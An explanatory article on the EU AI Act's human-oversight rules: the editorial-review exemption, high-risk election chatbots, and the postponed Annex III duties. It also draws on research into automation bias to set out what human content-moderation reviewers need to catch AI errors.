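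Under this exemption, the newspaper wouldn't have to label the fire story if an editor had reviewed the draft and the paper took responsibility for publishing it. This gives publishers a reason to keep editors involved. But the article doesn't specify how long the editor must spend or what they must check, so a publisher might claim the exemption after a review that would not have caught a false quotation. Because the paper has taken editorial responsibility, readers at least know whom to hold accountable for the error.

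Political persuasion falls under the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Point 8(b) of Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, covers AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. The chatbot that texts voters about the maternity ward would clearly qualify. The point excludes tools whose output doesn't reach people directly, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics or scheduling its volunteers.

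Whether point 8(b) covers a system depends largely on the word "intended". The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including what the provider says in advertisements and instructions. A company that advertises a chatbot for winning over undecided voters would have trouble denying that purpose. A general chatbot that a voter asks about candidates probably falls outside point 8(b), even if its answers change votes.

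The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias. Once a chatbot has sent a reply, the ability to stop the chatbot is more useful than the ability to reverse its output.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply to campaign chatbots. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. A guide to the new law, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives the delay for Annex III uses as 16 months, so the duties now start on 2 December 2027. The French presidential election in spring 2027 will take place before then.

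Awareness of automation bias may help less than the drafters of the AI Act hoped. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that training people about the bias made them less likely to follow wrong recommendations, but no less likely to miss events that the aid failed to point out. Adding a second person didn't reduce either kind of error. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for focusing on the companies that provide AI systems and so not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. A developer can warn reviewers about the bias, but the platform that employs them controls other parts of that context, such as their quotas.

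### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need enough time to find out something the system didn't know. In the staffing example, giving each referral two minutes instead of one would require 1,112 people. If this raised the share of errors they correct from 60% to 80%, the net reduction in errors would grow from 55,000 a day to 75,000. That improvement is surely worth another 556 salaries when the cases are bans that accuse someone of a crime, but probably not when they are suspected spam.

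The review also has to finish in time to prevent the harm, because restoring a campaign advertisement after the vote is too late. In October 2026, six days before Brazil's presidential runoff, the country's top electoral court gave Meta 24 hours to prove that it was treating both candidates equally. The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026) reports that Meta had mistakenly deactivated some of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's advertisements, but denied favouring either side.

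Reviewers can get useful information from the person who posted. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals over removals for hate speech, according to the Oversight Board. About eight in ten of those appealing used a new option to say what they had meant. Of these, a fifth said they were raising awareness and a third said they were joking. Some were surely lying, but their explanations still gave reviewers something specific to check. Even a one-minute review of each appeal would have kept about 670 people busy every day that month.

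The timing of the machine's verdict also matters. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice, such as having them decide before seeing it. They report that these methods reduced overreliance more than explaining the advice did. Participants disliked the most effective designs the most, so a platform that chooses tools based on reviewers' preferences may end up with less effective ones.

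Reviewers need the authority to overrule the system in practice as well as in their job description. They will tend to confirm its decisions if each disagreement puts them behind quota, or if they need a manager's signature to disagree but not to agree. The same applies to a night editor who can correct a model's headline but can't hold the story. Reviewers also need a way to report a bad rule to somebody who can change it, or they can only keep applying it.

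Human oversight improves later decisions when the platform uses the corrections. Successful appeals over the Colombian cartoon didn't protect people who posted it later, because Meta didn't use them to correct its bank. Reviewers also need feedback on their own decisions. A platform can mix decisions it knows to be wrong into their queue, count how many they reverse, and show them the ones they missed. Reviewers then see errors more often, which should help them stay alert. If they reverse hardly any of the planted errors, the platform should change the review process before it tells users that a person has checked their case.
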